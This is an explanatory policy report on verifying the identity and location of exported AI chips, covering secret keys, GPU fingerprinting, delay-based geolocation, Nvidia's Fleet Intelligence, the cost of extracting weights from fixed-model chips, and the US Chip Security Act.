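Anyone who knows a chip's serial number can repeat it, so the number alone proves little. A secret key is better evidence, because a chip can prove that it holds the key without revealing it.

Such keys come in pairs. The factory stores the private key inside the chip and records the matching public key next to the chip's serial number. RSA is a common scheme for this. In an example small enough to check by hand, the private key is 7, the public key is 3, and both sides know the number 33.

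1. The inspector picks a random number, say 5, and sends it to the chip. This is the challenge.
2. The chip raises it to the power of the private key, 5⁷ = 78,125, divides by 33 and sends back the remainder, 14. This is the signature.
3. The inspector raises 14 to the power of the public key, 14³ = 2,744, and divides by 33. The remainder is 5, the same as the challenge, so the reply is genuine.

Anyone could factor 33 into 3 and 11 and work out the private key. Real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody has publicly factored. The inspector picks a new challenge each time, so a recording of an old reply is useless.

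The inspector also has to know that the public key belongs to the right chip. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a technical proposal with no named author, has the manufacturer give each chip a signed certificate for its public key. Most GPUs can't handle the internet side of the exchange, so the server's CPU relays the messages. Under the proposal, the CPU must never have access to the chip's private key. Otherwise, the server could keep answering after someone had removed the GPU.

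The HC1 cards in the rack from the health-advice example all have the same circuit. If each chip had its own key, an inspector could tell them apart, but would still not know which one had produced the bad advice. To show that, the chip would have to sign a hash of the prompt and its answer, so that nobody could change either unnoticed. A customer could use such signatures to check what a cooperative supplier delivers, but the operator of the health site could leave them out.

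The proof also depends on the key staying secret. Nvidia's chips store the key as part of a security feature called Confidential Computing. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design this feature to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip, such as a smuggler. If someone copied the key, a decoy could answer in place of a chip that was already in another country.

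### Fingerprints from manufacturing differences

Tee and Happel suggest identifying a chip by a hardware fingerprint instead of a key. Two GPUs of the same model differ slightly because manufacturing is never uniform, and software can measure some of the differences. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) used such differences to tell apart seemingly identical PCs and phones through their web browsers, and the method kept working when environmental conditions changed.

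Tee and Happel's test makes a GPU's many processing units race to update a shared counter. In each round, one program thread on each unit tries to add 1 to the counter and records the value it reads there. The order in which the units reach the counter depends partly on the individual chip.

Suppose there are three units, A, B and C. On one chip, B arrives first, then A, then C, so the units note 1, 0 and 2. On another chip, A arrives first and they note 0, 1 and 2. The distance between the two fingerprints is the sum of the differences:

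|1 − 0| + |0 − 1| + |2 − 2| = 2

Over many rounds, the distance between two different chips becomes much larger than the distance between two runs on the same chip.

A single fingerprint would be easy to record and replay. The inspector therefore sends a random number, called a seed, that determines which threads take part and how long each one waits. Every seed gives a different fingerprint. Before selling the chip, the manufacturer would run the test with many seeds and store the results. The inspector would later use each seed only once.

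Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s from a cloud provider and ran the test ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. They treated eight of the ten runs as the factory's record and the other two as later checks. In 98.8 percent of checks, the closest record belonged to the right GPU. When they used two runs per check and kept the better match, they identified the right GPU every time.

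The 100 percent accuracy was measured on so few chips that its 95 percent confidence interval extends down to 98.5 percent. At that rate, checks on 100,000 GPUs would misidentify 1,500. A larger collection would also contain more pairs of GPUs that happen to be similar. But an inspector usually knows which chip is supposed to be answering, and comparing a reply with that chip's record is easier than finding the best match among 100,000.

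Tee and Happel do not establish whether the fingerprints stay the same after transport, a restart or a change of temperature. The scheme depends on this, because even an honestly sold chip goes through all three between the factory and its first check. *DRAWNAPART*'s results are encouraging, but it measured different devices in a different way. Tee and Happel also developed their test largely by trial and error, without a detailed understanding of the chip's internals, so it is hard to predict what might disrupt it.

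### Turning a delay into a distance

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If a server sends a challenge and receives the reply *t* milliseconds later, the signal has travelled to the chip and back in that time, so

distance ≤ 200 × *t* ÷ 2 = 100 × *t* kilometres

Suppose a server in Singapore receives a correct reply after 8 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 800 kilometres away, so it can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds.

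The chip is probably much closer than 800 kilometres, because cables take detours, and routers and the chip take time to process the message. The owner can add delay, but that only makes the chip look farther away. To make it look closer, the owner would have to get the reply to the server faster than a signal can travel. The chip can't reply early either, because it can't sign a challenge it hasn't received.

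Radio and satellite signals travel faster than signals in fibre, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond. In an earlier report also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gives this speed and suggests using it if an adversary might have such a link. The 8-millisecond reply would then put the chip within 1,200 kilometres of Singapore, which still excludes Shenzhen.

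A reply to one server shows only that the chip is somewhere within a circle around that server. The 800-kilometre circle around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and much of Sumatra, so the reply doesn't prove that the chip is in Singapore. If a second server in Kuala Lumpur receives a reply after 2 milliseconds, the chip is also within 200 kilometres of Kuala Lumpur. Singapore is about 300 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip can't be in Singapore. Each further server adds a circle, and the chip must be where all of them overlap. An owner can enlarge a circle by delaying the reply, but the chip will still be inside it.

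This guarantee doesn't apply to systems that estimate a chip's location from typical internet delays, since an owner can shift the estimate by delaying some replies more than others. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which this moved the apparent location by up to 1,000 kilometres. Proving that a chip is outside China is therefore easier than finding out where it is.

Each millisecond the chip spends computing its reply adds 100 kilometres to the limit, which is a serious problem for fingerprints because one run of Tee and Happel's test takes about 2.9 seconds. The inspector can subtract the expected run time, but if it varies by just 1 percent, the error is 29 milliseconds, or 2,900 kilometres, which is more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. Someone who found a way to run the test slightly faster could also use the saved time to hide that the chip had been moved. A fingerprint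 test for location would need to be far shorter or have an extremely steady run time. Until such a test exists, keys are more practical, even though someone might copy them.

### What real networks allow

IAPS illustrated the method with measured delays between data centres. A one-way signal from Tokyo to Osaka took 4.665 milliseconds, which puts a chip in Tokyo within 933 kilometres of Osaka and so outside China. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 kilometres. The area within that limit includes much of China and all of Japan, so a slow reply neither proves nor rules out smuggling.

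If the check assumes that signals travel at 300 kilometres per millisecond, the limit for the Tokyo chip rises to 1,400 kilometres. That just reaches Shanghai, so an honest owner in Tokyo would fail the check. IAPS tried this speed on real delays and thinks more than half of the chips that are where their owners say they are might fail.

Some connections are so indirect that their delays are useless for locating a chip. Seoul and Shanghai are relatively close, yet IAPS found an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between them, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava. The formula would put the maximum distance at 35,600 kilometres, but no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart.

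The main remedy is to put servers closer to the chips. A server in Tokyo could clear a Tokyo chip even at the higher speed. Repeating the measurement also helps, because congestion can only add delay. In the unsigned proposal, each server sends about 20 signals in a row and keeps the fastest reply. The proposal also replaces the physical limit with a curve based on measurements between servers at known locations, chosen so that about 95 percent of those measurements fall within it. This gives smaller circles, but an owner with an unusually fast private line could make a chip seem closer than it is. An agency that mainly wants to avoid clearing a smuggled chip by mistake should therefore rely on the physical limit and accept that more chips that haven't been smuggled will need a second check.

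With enough servers, the method is accurate enough to show which side of most borders a chip is on. The unsigned proposal cites a European study that located machines to within 100 kilometres using 80 servers, and a US study that needed 450 for a similar result. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That would not reliably distinguish Singapore from the data centres just across the strait in Johor, Malaysia. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) overstates the precision by comparing the idea to Apple's Find My, which can lead someone to a lost phone.

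### Costs and the comparison with inspections

IAPS estimates that a few dozen servers would cover the world well enough to detect smuggling. Each would cost roughly $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. For 50 servers over three years, that comes to between $375,000 and $1.1 million, in line with IAPS's estimate of less than $1 million for several years. That estimate seems to leave out most of the staff who would investigate suspicious results, and they would probably cost much more than the servers.

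Many recent GPUs would not need new hardware. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) argues that a firmware update would be enough. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s. This is good evidence that the software runs on these chips, but much weaker evidence about how often the method would raise false alarms across thousands of data centres with different networks.

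CSET's September 2026 study is the most thorough comparison of methods. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews Jacob Feldgoise, one of the study's researchers. The team assessed whether five kinds of check were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable: visits by inspectors, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes GPS and reply delays. Only visits and reply delays met all four criteria.

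IAPS explains that cheap equipment can imitate GPS signals and that a chip inside a data centre may not receive them at all. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warns that an owner could stage video evidence or generate it with AI.

The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of the two methods that had passed. Site visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than measuring reply delays did. Simulated costs depend on the assumptions behind them, but a result that holds in every scenario is hard to dismiss. It is also plausible because a server can check thousands of chips in a day, while an inspector has to travel to each site.

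Feldgoise still says that reply delays have serious limitations, and recommends visits as a follow-up. Avellar similarly suggests checking delays first, then making a video call or visit when something looks wrong. This would suit the Bureau of Industry and Security, which has few staff. Tim Fist, a former engineer who directs emerging technology policy at the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, says in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* that the bureau currently has no idea which exported chips to investigate first. A rough location for each chip would let the bureau set aside those that are very probably where they should be.

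### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that could do some of this. Before its release, an Nvidia official said the software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with servers run by Nvidia, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Customers could choose whether to install it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* noted that this limited its use against smugglers, who were unlikely to install it.

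The service became generally available in May 2026 and is free. NVIDIA's technical introduction describes a small program on each server that sends data about its GPUs to a cloud service. The service can also request attestation, a signed statement from the GPU, and compare its contents with reference values for genuine hardware and firmware.

Fleet Intelligence doesn't offer attestation for every chip it covers. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) lists three supported generations, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but only the last two have attestation in the service. For Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, Nvidia has to rely more on what the customer's server reports, and the customer controls that server.

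On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced a requirement for "neocloud" providers outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI computing power, to use Fleet Intelligence. According to the press release quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, customers can use the tool to "verify the identity and location of their products" for Bureau of Industry and Security audits.

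Nvidia says the tool monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. This is a small share of what Nvidia has sold. Megaspeed alone imported about 136,000.

The requirement's effect will depend on details Nvidia has not announced. Voltgrid News notes that it has no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no penalties for companies that fail to comply. Nvidia has also not specified how audits will verify a location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Audits could catch a false declaration if they use reply delays and attestation, but they add little to an ordinary inventory if they use an address the customer types in.

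Nvidia would also need to compare the reports with sales records to notice missing GPUs, because a server that smugglers divert before anyone installs the software will never appear in Fleet Intelligence. A shell company that claims not to be a neocloud may not fall under the requirement.

Honest customers have a reason to cooperate if it speeds up their orders. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a server company with a hub in Malaysia, would gladly promise to install the tool if that helped his company get approval for shipments. Rudometkin also worried that the wider set of new US rules would slow business with customers who had already passed background checks.

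### Objections to location checks

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require location checks on chips. Chip companies seem to dislike this requirement, according to Transformer's article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

Avellar warns that delay checks reveal little during shipping and storage, because a chip in a box can't reply. In the Megaspeed case, the checks could not have shown whether the missing GPUs were in a warehouse or in China, but they would have identified the GPUs that had never come online, and an inspector could have asked to see them. Such inspections would become routine if owners had to present any chip that had not replied within, say, 90 days of delivery. The unsigned proposal similarly requires owners to report resales and decommissioning. For data centres that keep their chips off the internet for security reasons, the CAIS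 Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to periodic on-site audits.

Copied keys are a more serious problem, since a determined smuggler has plenty of time alone with the chip. If every chip has a different key, each copied key provides cover for only one chip. A registry could also raise an alarm if the same key were used in two distant places at once, but this would not catch a smuggler who connects only the decoy to the inspector's servers. Governments with large budgets could probably defeat the checks for at least some chips. For a company trying to move thousands of GPUs unnoticed, attacking each one would be expensive.

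The privacy objection depends on what the system collects. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could give the United States a back door into its chips, TRT World reports. Nvidia denies this. It also denies using secret tracking devices, according to *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* (Morales, 2026). Critics of the bill compare it to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the US government. In a separate reply to critics, the CAIS Action Fund says the bill's text explicitly forbids back doors.

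A simple delay check reveals that a chip is switched on, along with its network address and rough location, without requiring access to the owner's data. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including power use and temperature, which could reveal how busy a data centre is. A government could reduce this privacy concern by requiring only the delay check. Fingerprints carry a different risk. *DRAWNAPART* warns that websites could use them to recognise people's devices, and people can't delete a manufacturing variation as they can a cookie.

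False alarms are probably the main practical difficulty. Suppose smugglers have taken 1,000 of 100,000 GPUs, and 5 percent of the others fail a check because of slow connections. Even if the check catches every smuggled GPU, it also flags 4,950 honest ones, so only about 17 percent of the alarms are real:

1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 4,950) ≈ 0.17

That would be a poor basis for punishing anyone, but it is 17 times better than choosing GPUs to inspect at random. If failures were independent from day to day, flagging only the GPUs that failed on three days would reduce the false alarms to about 12. Failures caused by congestion may be independent, but an indirect cable route would make the same honest data centre fail every time. Since all its GPUs would fail together, though, a single visit or a nearby server could resolve thousands of alarms at once.

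Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that even a correct location may mean little. A GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and no delay measurement can tell the two apart. TecnoAndroid makes a similar point about companies that rent computing power abroad without importing any chips. A check that finds physically smuggled chips is still useful, even if it can't find remote customers. The hosting company's account records are a better source for finding those customers.

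### Adding the checks to a fixed-model chip

A key would be more informative in a fixed-model chip than in a GPU. A signed reply from an H200 proves which H200 sent it, but not which model is running, because the owner can load any model onto the chip. A signed reply from a fixed-model chip also identifies the base model, if the manufacturer's records link each key to a mask version. The chip would have to identify any adapter in a separate signed statement.

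The manufacturer would have to write a different key into each chip's fuses or other permanent memory, and add a small circuit that signs challenges without revealing the key. The masks can't hold the key because a mask prints the same pattern on every chip, and the HC1's SRAM can't because it loses its contents when the power goes off. Test equipment already burns unique numbers into many chips, so the extra factory step should be manageable. IAPS notes that AMD's AI chips probably already have a security processor that could handle such checks. AMD now owns Taalas, so it may be able to reuse that design in Taalas's chips.

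The key should be on the same piece of silicon as the weights. Putting it in a separate security chip on the card would be cheaper, but then a correct reply would only prove that the security chip was present. Someone could move that chip to another card, much as the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly moved serial-number stickers.

Tee and Happel's fingerprint test won't run on an HC1, which can't load the program that makes processing units race each other. The model's answers won't distinguish one chip from another either, since identical digital circuits should give identical answers. The chip's SRAM might be more useful. When an SRAM cell powers up, tiny manufacturing differences push it towards a 0 or a 1, and most cells settle the same way each time. Chip designers already use this pattern to identify other kinds of chip. The maker of a fixed-model chip would have to record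 each chip's pattern at the factory and let an inspector read part of the SRAM before the chip overwrites it. Reading the pattern requires restarting the chip, so this check suits occasional inspections rather than daily ones.

For a card in a connected server, location checks would work as they do for a GPU. The server's processor would pass the challenge to the card and return the signed reply. The card would not need its own clock, because the distant server does the timing, but it would need to sign quickly. If a cheap security circuit took 50 milliseconds to sign, and the inspector could not be sure that it always took that long, the location estimate could be off by up to 5,000 kilometres.

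| Check | What the maker would have to add | Card in a connected server | Appliance with no network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret key | A different key in each chip and a signing circuit | Works remotely | Works when an inspector plugs in |
| Hardware fingerprint | A way to read the SRAM at start-up, and a factory record | Works after a restart, if the server passes on the data | Works when an inspector plugs in |
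| Reply delay | Software to pass on challenges, and a fast, steady signing circuit | Works while the server is online | Impossible without a network connection |
| Signed answers | A circuit that signs a hash of each prompt and answer | Works if the operator passes on the signature | Works if the appliance can display or export the signature |

If an appliance never connects to a network, an inspector has to visit it to check its chip. Suppose a clinic has a box with a fixed-model chip that summarises patients' notes. An inspector could connect a laptop to the box, send a challenge and check the signature. This would prove which chip it was and which base model it contained, and the visit itself would establish its location. But the inspector would have to know where to look, and the owner could move the box the next day.

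The maker could add a network port or a mobile modem and require the box to connect once a month. Each connection would show roughly where the box was at that moment, but not where it was in the weeks between. Connecting the box would also remove one of the main reasons to buy it, which is that patients' notes never leave the building. A clinic might accept a port that carries only challenges and signatures if an outside expert could confirm that it carries nothing else.

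Monthly location checks would be excessive for a talking toy. They would require a modem in a cheap product and give whoever ran them a list of homes with children. A key that works only over a cable or at very short range would avoid both problems and still let an investigator who already has the toy confirm that its chip is genuine and look up the model.

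## Where the trail ends: weight files, extraction and re-manufacture

Factory records and a secret key can show where a fixed-model chip came from. They reveal the origin of an answer on a screen only if that answer came from such a chip. Suppose the regulator in the health-advice example wants to persuade a judge that the dangerous advice came from a chip with a known history. The argument has three steps:

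1. The output came from a fixed-model chip.
2. Every chip that contains this model came from one known mask set.
3. A known foundry used that mask set, and only for known buyers.

If all three are true, the copy came from that foundry and went to one of those buyers. The logic is valid, but the doubts multiply. A judge who is 90 percent sure of each step, assuming the earlier ones are true, can be only 73 percent sure of the conclusion:

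0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

The conclusion is also less informative than the regulator might hope, because it may apply to 200,000 identical chips, and a known buyer could be a shell company or have resold the cards.

### When the weights also exist as a file

For the HC1, the first step fails because anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B. Elektroniktidningen's *Hårdkodad AI med galen prestanda* notes that the model is free for anyone with fewer than 700 million users. If 1,000 websites run it and ten of them use HC1 cards, a site recognised as running the model has a 1 percent chance of using one. An extremely fast answer would raise that chance a lot. AMD's sales records would not help with the other 990 sites.

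A secret model is a better case for tracing. *AI baked into silicon* (2026) argues that people can't copy chips the way they copy software, so anyone who wants to misuse a model on a chip has to get hold of a chip. This is right about someone who has only the chip. However, every fixed-model chip starts as a file, and several companies are likely to keep versions of it:

| Who | What they hold |
|---|---|
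| Developer | The master file and its backups |
| Chip designer | The rounded weights and the layout file |
| Mask maker | The part of the layout that carries the weights |
| Foundry | The masks, and often the layout file |

The first step can fail without any theft. The Next Platform imagined OpenAI and Anthropic ordering chips with their own models built in. Both companies already run their models on ordinary accelerators, so an answer could come from either kind of hardware. The regulator would then need the developer's account logs as well as the chip records.

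A developer could make the first step much more convincing by deleting every file once the chips were finished. But the developer could then not make a corrected version from the same weights, and an inspector could no longer compare the masks with the original file. Few developers would accept that for a model that was expensive to train.

Keeping the files secret is also difficult. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says the leading AI companies are not protected against a state that makes them a priority target. The speaker also mentions an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. That case involved chip designs rather than weights, but a fixed-model chip's design contains the weights.

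Building the model into a chip gives more people access to it. *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) presents a score for attacks that involve reverse engineering a chip, which depends partly on whether the attacker is, for example, a customer, the foundry or one of the designers. A customer has to take the chip apart to learn what is in it. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) points out that a foundry can recover the circuit directly from the layout file. Estimates of the cost of extracting weights from a finished chip therefore don't apply to a dishonest foundry employee.

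Hepp and colleagues list two defences that would help here: restricting who can see the masks and layout files, and split manufacturing, in which different foundries make different layers. Fixed-model chips seem well suited to split manufacturing because most of their layers are the same for every model. One foundry could make the common layers, and a second could add the layers with the weights. Only the second would see the model, so splitting the work reduces the number of possible leaks but doesn't eliminate them.

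### What it costs to get the weights out of a chip

Someone without access to the weight files could buy a chip and try to recover the weights from it. Specialists do this kind of work by photographing a chip's layers under an electron microscope, or by measuring its power use or radio emissions while it runs.

Li claims that hardwiring a model raises the cost of extraction from $2,000 to over $50,000. The lower figure is for copying the weights from a GPU with software, and it varies within the paper. It is $2,000 in the abstract and $1,000 in a chart, while the text lists an equipment cost of $0 and less than an hour of work.

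The upper figure does not fit Li's own prices. For a chip made on a 28-nanometre process, Li estimates three to six months of work in a laboratory that costs $5,000 to $10,000 a day to rent. At those prices, $50,000 would pay for five to ten days. Even the shortest and cheapest project would cost nine times as much:

90 days × $5,000 = $450,000

Six months at the higher price would cost $1.8 million. A thief might not need the laboratory every day, since much of the work is analysing pictures on a computer. But to keep the cost near $50,000, they would have to finish the laboratory work within ten days, and they would need experts to do it.

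An independent estimate puts the cost of reading out the ROM of one highly secure chip at only about €30,000, including materials, machines and expertise. The estimate comes from *Reverse engineering and analytic code extraction* (Lanieri, 2019), which describes work done in less than three months during an internship at Texplained, a French hardware security company. Lanieri was a student with no previous experience of reverse engineering, but had help from Texplained's specialists and software.

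| Basis of the estimate | Chip | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Li's stated barrier | Language model at 28 nm | Over $50,000 |
| Li's rental prices for three months | Language model at 28 nm | $450,000 to $900,000 |
| Li's rental prices for six months | Language model at 28 nm | $900,000 to $1.8 million |
| Li's prices for buying the equipment | Language model at 28 nm | $500,000 to $2 million |
| Lanieri's project | ROM of a secure chip | About €30,000 |

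The projects differ mainly in size. *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019) describes how researchers read a processor's ROM from images. The ROM's three main blocks held about 30 kilobytes each. Eight billion weights at 3 bits each take up 3 gigabytes, more than 30,000 times as much as the three blocks combined. The cost would not rise in proportion, because software can read most of the images, and Lanieri already used scripts to turn images into bits. But a thief would still have to photograph a far larger area without damaging it.

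Encryption makes the comparison less favourable to fixed-model chips. The data that Lanieri recovered was encrypted, so Texplained still had to find and understand the circuit that decrypts it, which Lanieri expected to take up to another month. A designer can encrypt an ordinary ROM because the chip decrypts the data before using it. A fixed-model chip multiplies by the weights where they are stored, so a designer probably can't encrypt them without losing much of the benefit of hardwiring.

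A thief might also be able to use an imperfect copy of the weights. A language model usually still works after small changes to many of its weights, whereas one wrong bit can crash an ordinary program. Taalas's models, for example, still work after heavy rounding, although random reading errors could do more damage than careful rounding.

The strongest protection for a chip like the HC1 is its advanced manufacturing process. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering. Among the papers on reading out chips that named the process, most dealt with processes between 180 and 28 nanometres. Only four papers dealt with processes at 22 nanometres or below, and none with the newest type of transistor. The equipment costs millions of dollars, people still have to correct the software's errors by hand, and a perfect result requires several samples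 of the same chip. The HC1 uses a 6-nanometre process, and nobody appears to have published a successful attempt at reading out a chip like it.

However, published research doesn't show what governments can do. Karadağ and colleagues note that these techniques are used mostly for national security and supply-chain checks, where people have little reason to publish. Extracting a small model from a 28-nanometre chip would, at a reasonable guess, cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Extracting one from an HC1 would probably cost millions, and only a few laboratories could try.

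Measuring a chip's signals while it runs might be cheaper. The equipment Li lists for this costs about $70,000, and Li concedes that fixed weights are vulnerable because they produce the same signals repeatedly. But past attacks of this kind mostly recovered cryptographic keys of a few hundred bits rather than billions of weights. *Kraken* (2026), a study of neural networks' electromagnetic emissions, describes extracting the weights of large language models this way as largely unexplored.

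*Kraken* also points out that a thief may not need most of the weights. If an operator has added an adapter to a public model, only the adapter is secret. This is the case for an HC1 with an adapter, and the adapter may also be in a file on the operator's server. Someone who obtained the adapter could download Llama 3.1 8B, add the adapter to it, and run a close imitation of the operator's system on a GPU. Even an answer with clear signs of a private adapter is therefore weak evidence that the operator's chip produced it.

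Whether anyone would pay for extraction depends on what the weights are worth. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a catalogue of hardware weaknesses, recommends that extracting a secret from a chip should cost more than the secret is worth. Li considers hardwiring a practical deterrent for models that cost $500,000 to $5 million to train. Even the corrected extraction costs of $450,000 to $1.8 million are below most of that range, so these chips often wouldn't meet MITRE's standard. But training cost may overstate what a thief would gain, because a model loses value as better ones appear, and it would be three to six months older by the time the thief had it.

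The main problem for tracing is that a thief needs to extract the weights only once. If a thief spends $1.8 million on extraction and makes 10,000 copies of the file, each copy costs $180 and has no factory record. The first step of the argument is then doubtful for every answer from that model, including answers from genuine chips.

Taking a chip apart destroys it, so if the owner has to present every chip to an inspector, the missing ones might expose the thief. A thief could avoid this by buying chips through a shell company or using chips from broken or discarded devices.

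### Extra chips from the original foundry

The second and third steps can fail even if the answer did come from a fixed-model chip, because someone else may have had that chip made. The easiest way to do this is overproduction, in which the foundry makes more chips than the designer ordered and sells the extras. The foundry already has the masks, so its main cost is the wafers. Li puts a wafer on a cutting-edge process at $15,000 or more. At $15,000, a lot of 25 wafers costs $375,000 and holds about 1,500 chips of the HC1's size, so each chip costs about $250 before packaging, or somewhat more if many are defective.

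The extra chips would be made from the same masks as the genuine ones, so no one could tell them apart by examining the circuit. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* notes that a foundry selling on the black market has no obligation to test the extra chips thoroughly. A buyer might notice that more of them fail, but a regulator would not notice this from reading a website's answers.

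A foundry like TSMC has little reason to sell 1,500 unauthorized chips, because it would risk losing its customers' trust. Many employees and a packaging company would also have to cooperate or fail to notice. The risk of unauthorized production is greater at a small factory that has few other customers, or at one whose government wants the chips.

Designers can protect themselves by making each chip inactive until they unlock it. *ICtoken* (2024) proposes combining this with a shared record of each chip's owners. A foundry could still make extra chips, but they would not work and would be missing from the designer's records. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) says that attackers have broken many earlier locking techniques because they did not use provably secure methods, and proposes combining such techniques with encryption.

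Even without a lock, a list of every genuine chip's key would expose an extra chip, because its key would not be on the list. The designer should control the step that writes the keys, because a foundry that both writes them and reports them to the designer could add its extra chips to the list. Someone must still find a chip before its key can be checked.

### A second mask set

Someone with the weights can also order a new chip design from a different foundry. This may be legal for a public model. Taalas turned Meta's published weights into a chip, and a competitor could do the same. There would then be two mask sets for Llama 3.1 8B, and AMD's records would cover only one. To copy a secret model, a counterfeiter would first need to obtain a leaked weight file or extract the weights.

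How hard this is depends mainly on the process. Only a handful of companies can make chips as advanced as the HC1, chiefly TSMC, Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC. A stolen HC1 layout would have limited use outside TSMC, because each foundry has its own design rules and a counterfeiter would have to redo much of the work. A full set of masks for a 5-nanometre process also costs around $30 million. *AI baked into silicon* suggests that China might be able to make chips like the HC1 because the process is a few generations old. So watching TSMC alone would not be enough, but a monitor with access to all four companies' mask orders could probably account for nearly every such chip.

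This would not work at 28 nanometres. Many foundries in several countries offer that process, and Li puts the cost of a mask set at $2 million to $3 million. At $2.5 million, the masks add $250 to the cost of each chip in a run of 10,000, but only $2.50 in a run of a million. A counterfeiter who wanted a few copies would do better to run the weight file on a GPU. Making chips would pay mainly for someone selling large numbers of cheap devices, whose owners are also the hardest to find.

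Older processes do limit the size of the model. Li estimates that a model with 1.1 billion weights fits on one 28-nanometre chip, and that one with seven billion needs eight chips, or 18 if the wiring takes more space. The real numbers are probably higher, given the errors in Li's area calculation.

Li also seems to underestimate the cost of the larger model by including only one mask set in its price. Eight full sets, one for each chip's weights, would cost $16 million to $24 million, although sharing the common masks would reduce this a lot. At the same number of weights per chip, a model with 120 billion weights would need about 140 to 310 chips. Unauthorised manufacture on older processes is therefore mostly a concern for small models, like those in a talking toy.

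A second manufacturer's chip would usually look different under a microscope, even with the same model in it, because its designers would have arranged the circuit differently. An investigator who has the chip could therefore see that it isn't an HC1. The investigator would then know that AMD's records can't show where the chip came from, but not which factory made it.

### How much a chip's origin proves

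How well the three-step argument works depends on whether the weights are secret and how advanced the process is. For this argument, a secret model counts as public once its weights leak. An answer recorded before the leak would still be good evidence, but the judge may not know when the leak happened, or that it happened at all. Lanieri notes that usually only the attacker knows about a security breach.

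| Weights and process | Where else could the answer have come from? | Who else could make the chip? | What do the chip records prove about a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, advanced | The developer's servers or a stolen file | The original foundry, by overproducing, or one of a few others after a leak | A lot, if the developer can account for its files and the foundry for its wafers |
| Secret, older | The same places, or a file that someone extracted from a chip | The original foundry, or any of many others after a leak | A fair amount at first, but less as more people have the chance to extract the weights |
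| Public, advanced (HC1) | Any computer that can run the model | A customer of one of a few foundries | Little if the investigator has only an answer, but a lot if they have the chip |
| Public, older | Any computer that can run the model | A customer of any of many foundries | Almost nothing from an answer alone; with the chip in hand, a lot only if its key is on the maker's list |

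## Laws on tracking chips, and whether they cover fixed-model chips

The United States doesn't yet have a general law requiring companies to check where AI chips are after export, but it will probably have one soon. On 3 December 2026, the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act's drafters had GPUs in foreign data centres in mind. Whether the act would cover a fixed-model chip depends largely on a speed score that is hard to calculate for a chip like the HC1.

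### What the Chip Security Act would require

The most recent full text of the act is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in late June. It would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that is exported, or moved within or between foreign countries. The mechanism would have to allow a reliable check on whether the chip was illegally diverted to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

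The word "mechanism" suggests a part inside the chip, but the definition also includes ordinary inspections. Commerce could accept any of these:

- regular audits or inventories at the customer's approved site
- regular statements from a US-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips and has kept them under its continuous control
- signal-based checks, in which a trusted server times the chip's reply
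- other methods that Commerce finds convincing

The bill calls the companies' statements "attestations", whereas attestation in the technical sense comes from the chip. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and customers, so one data centre might have to install software while another might only have to admit an inspector twice a year.

Under the June text, Commerce could require companies to report any chip that a check fails to clear, after a reasonable time for repairs, along with any evidence of tampering. An August 2025 version from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) made notification compulsory for licence holders.

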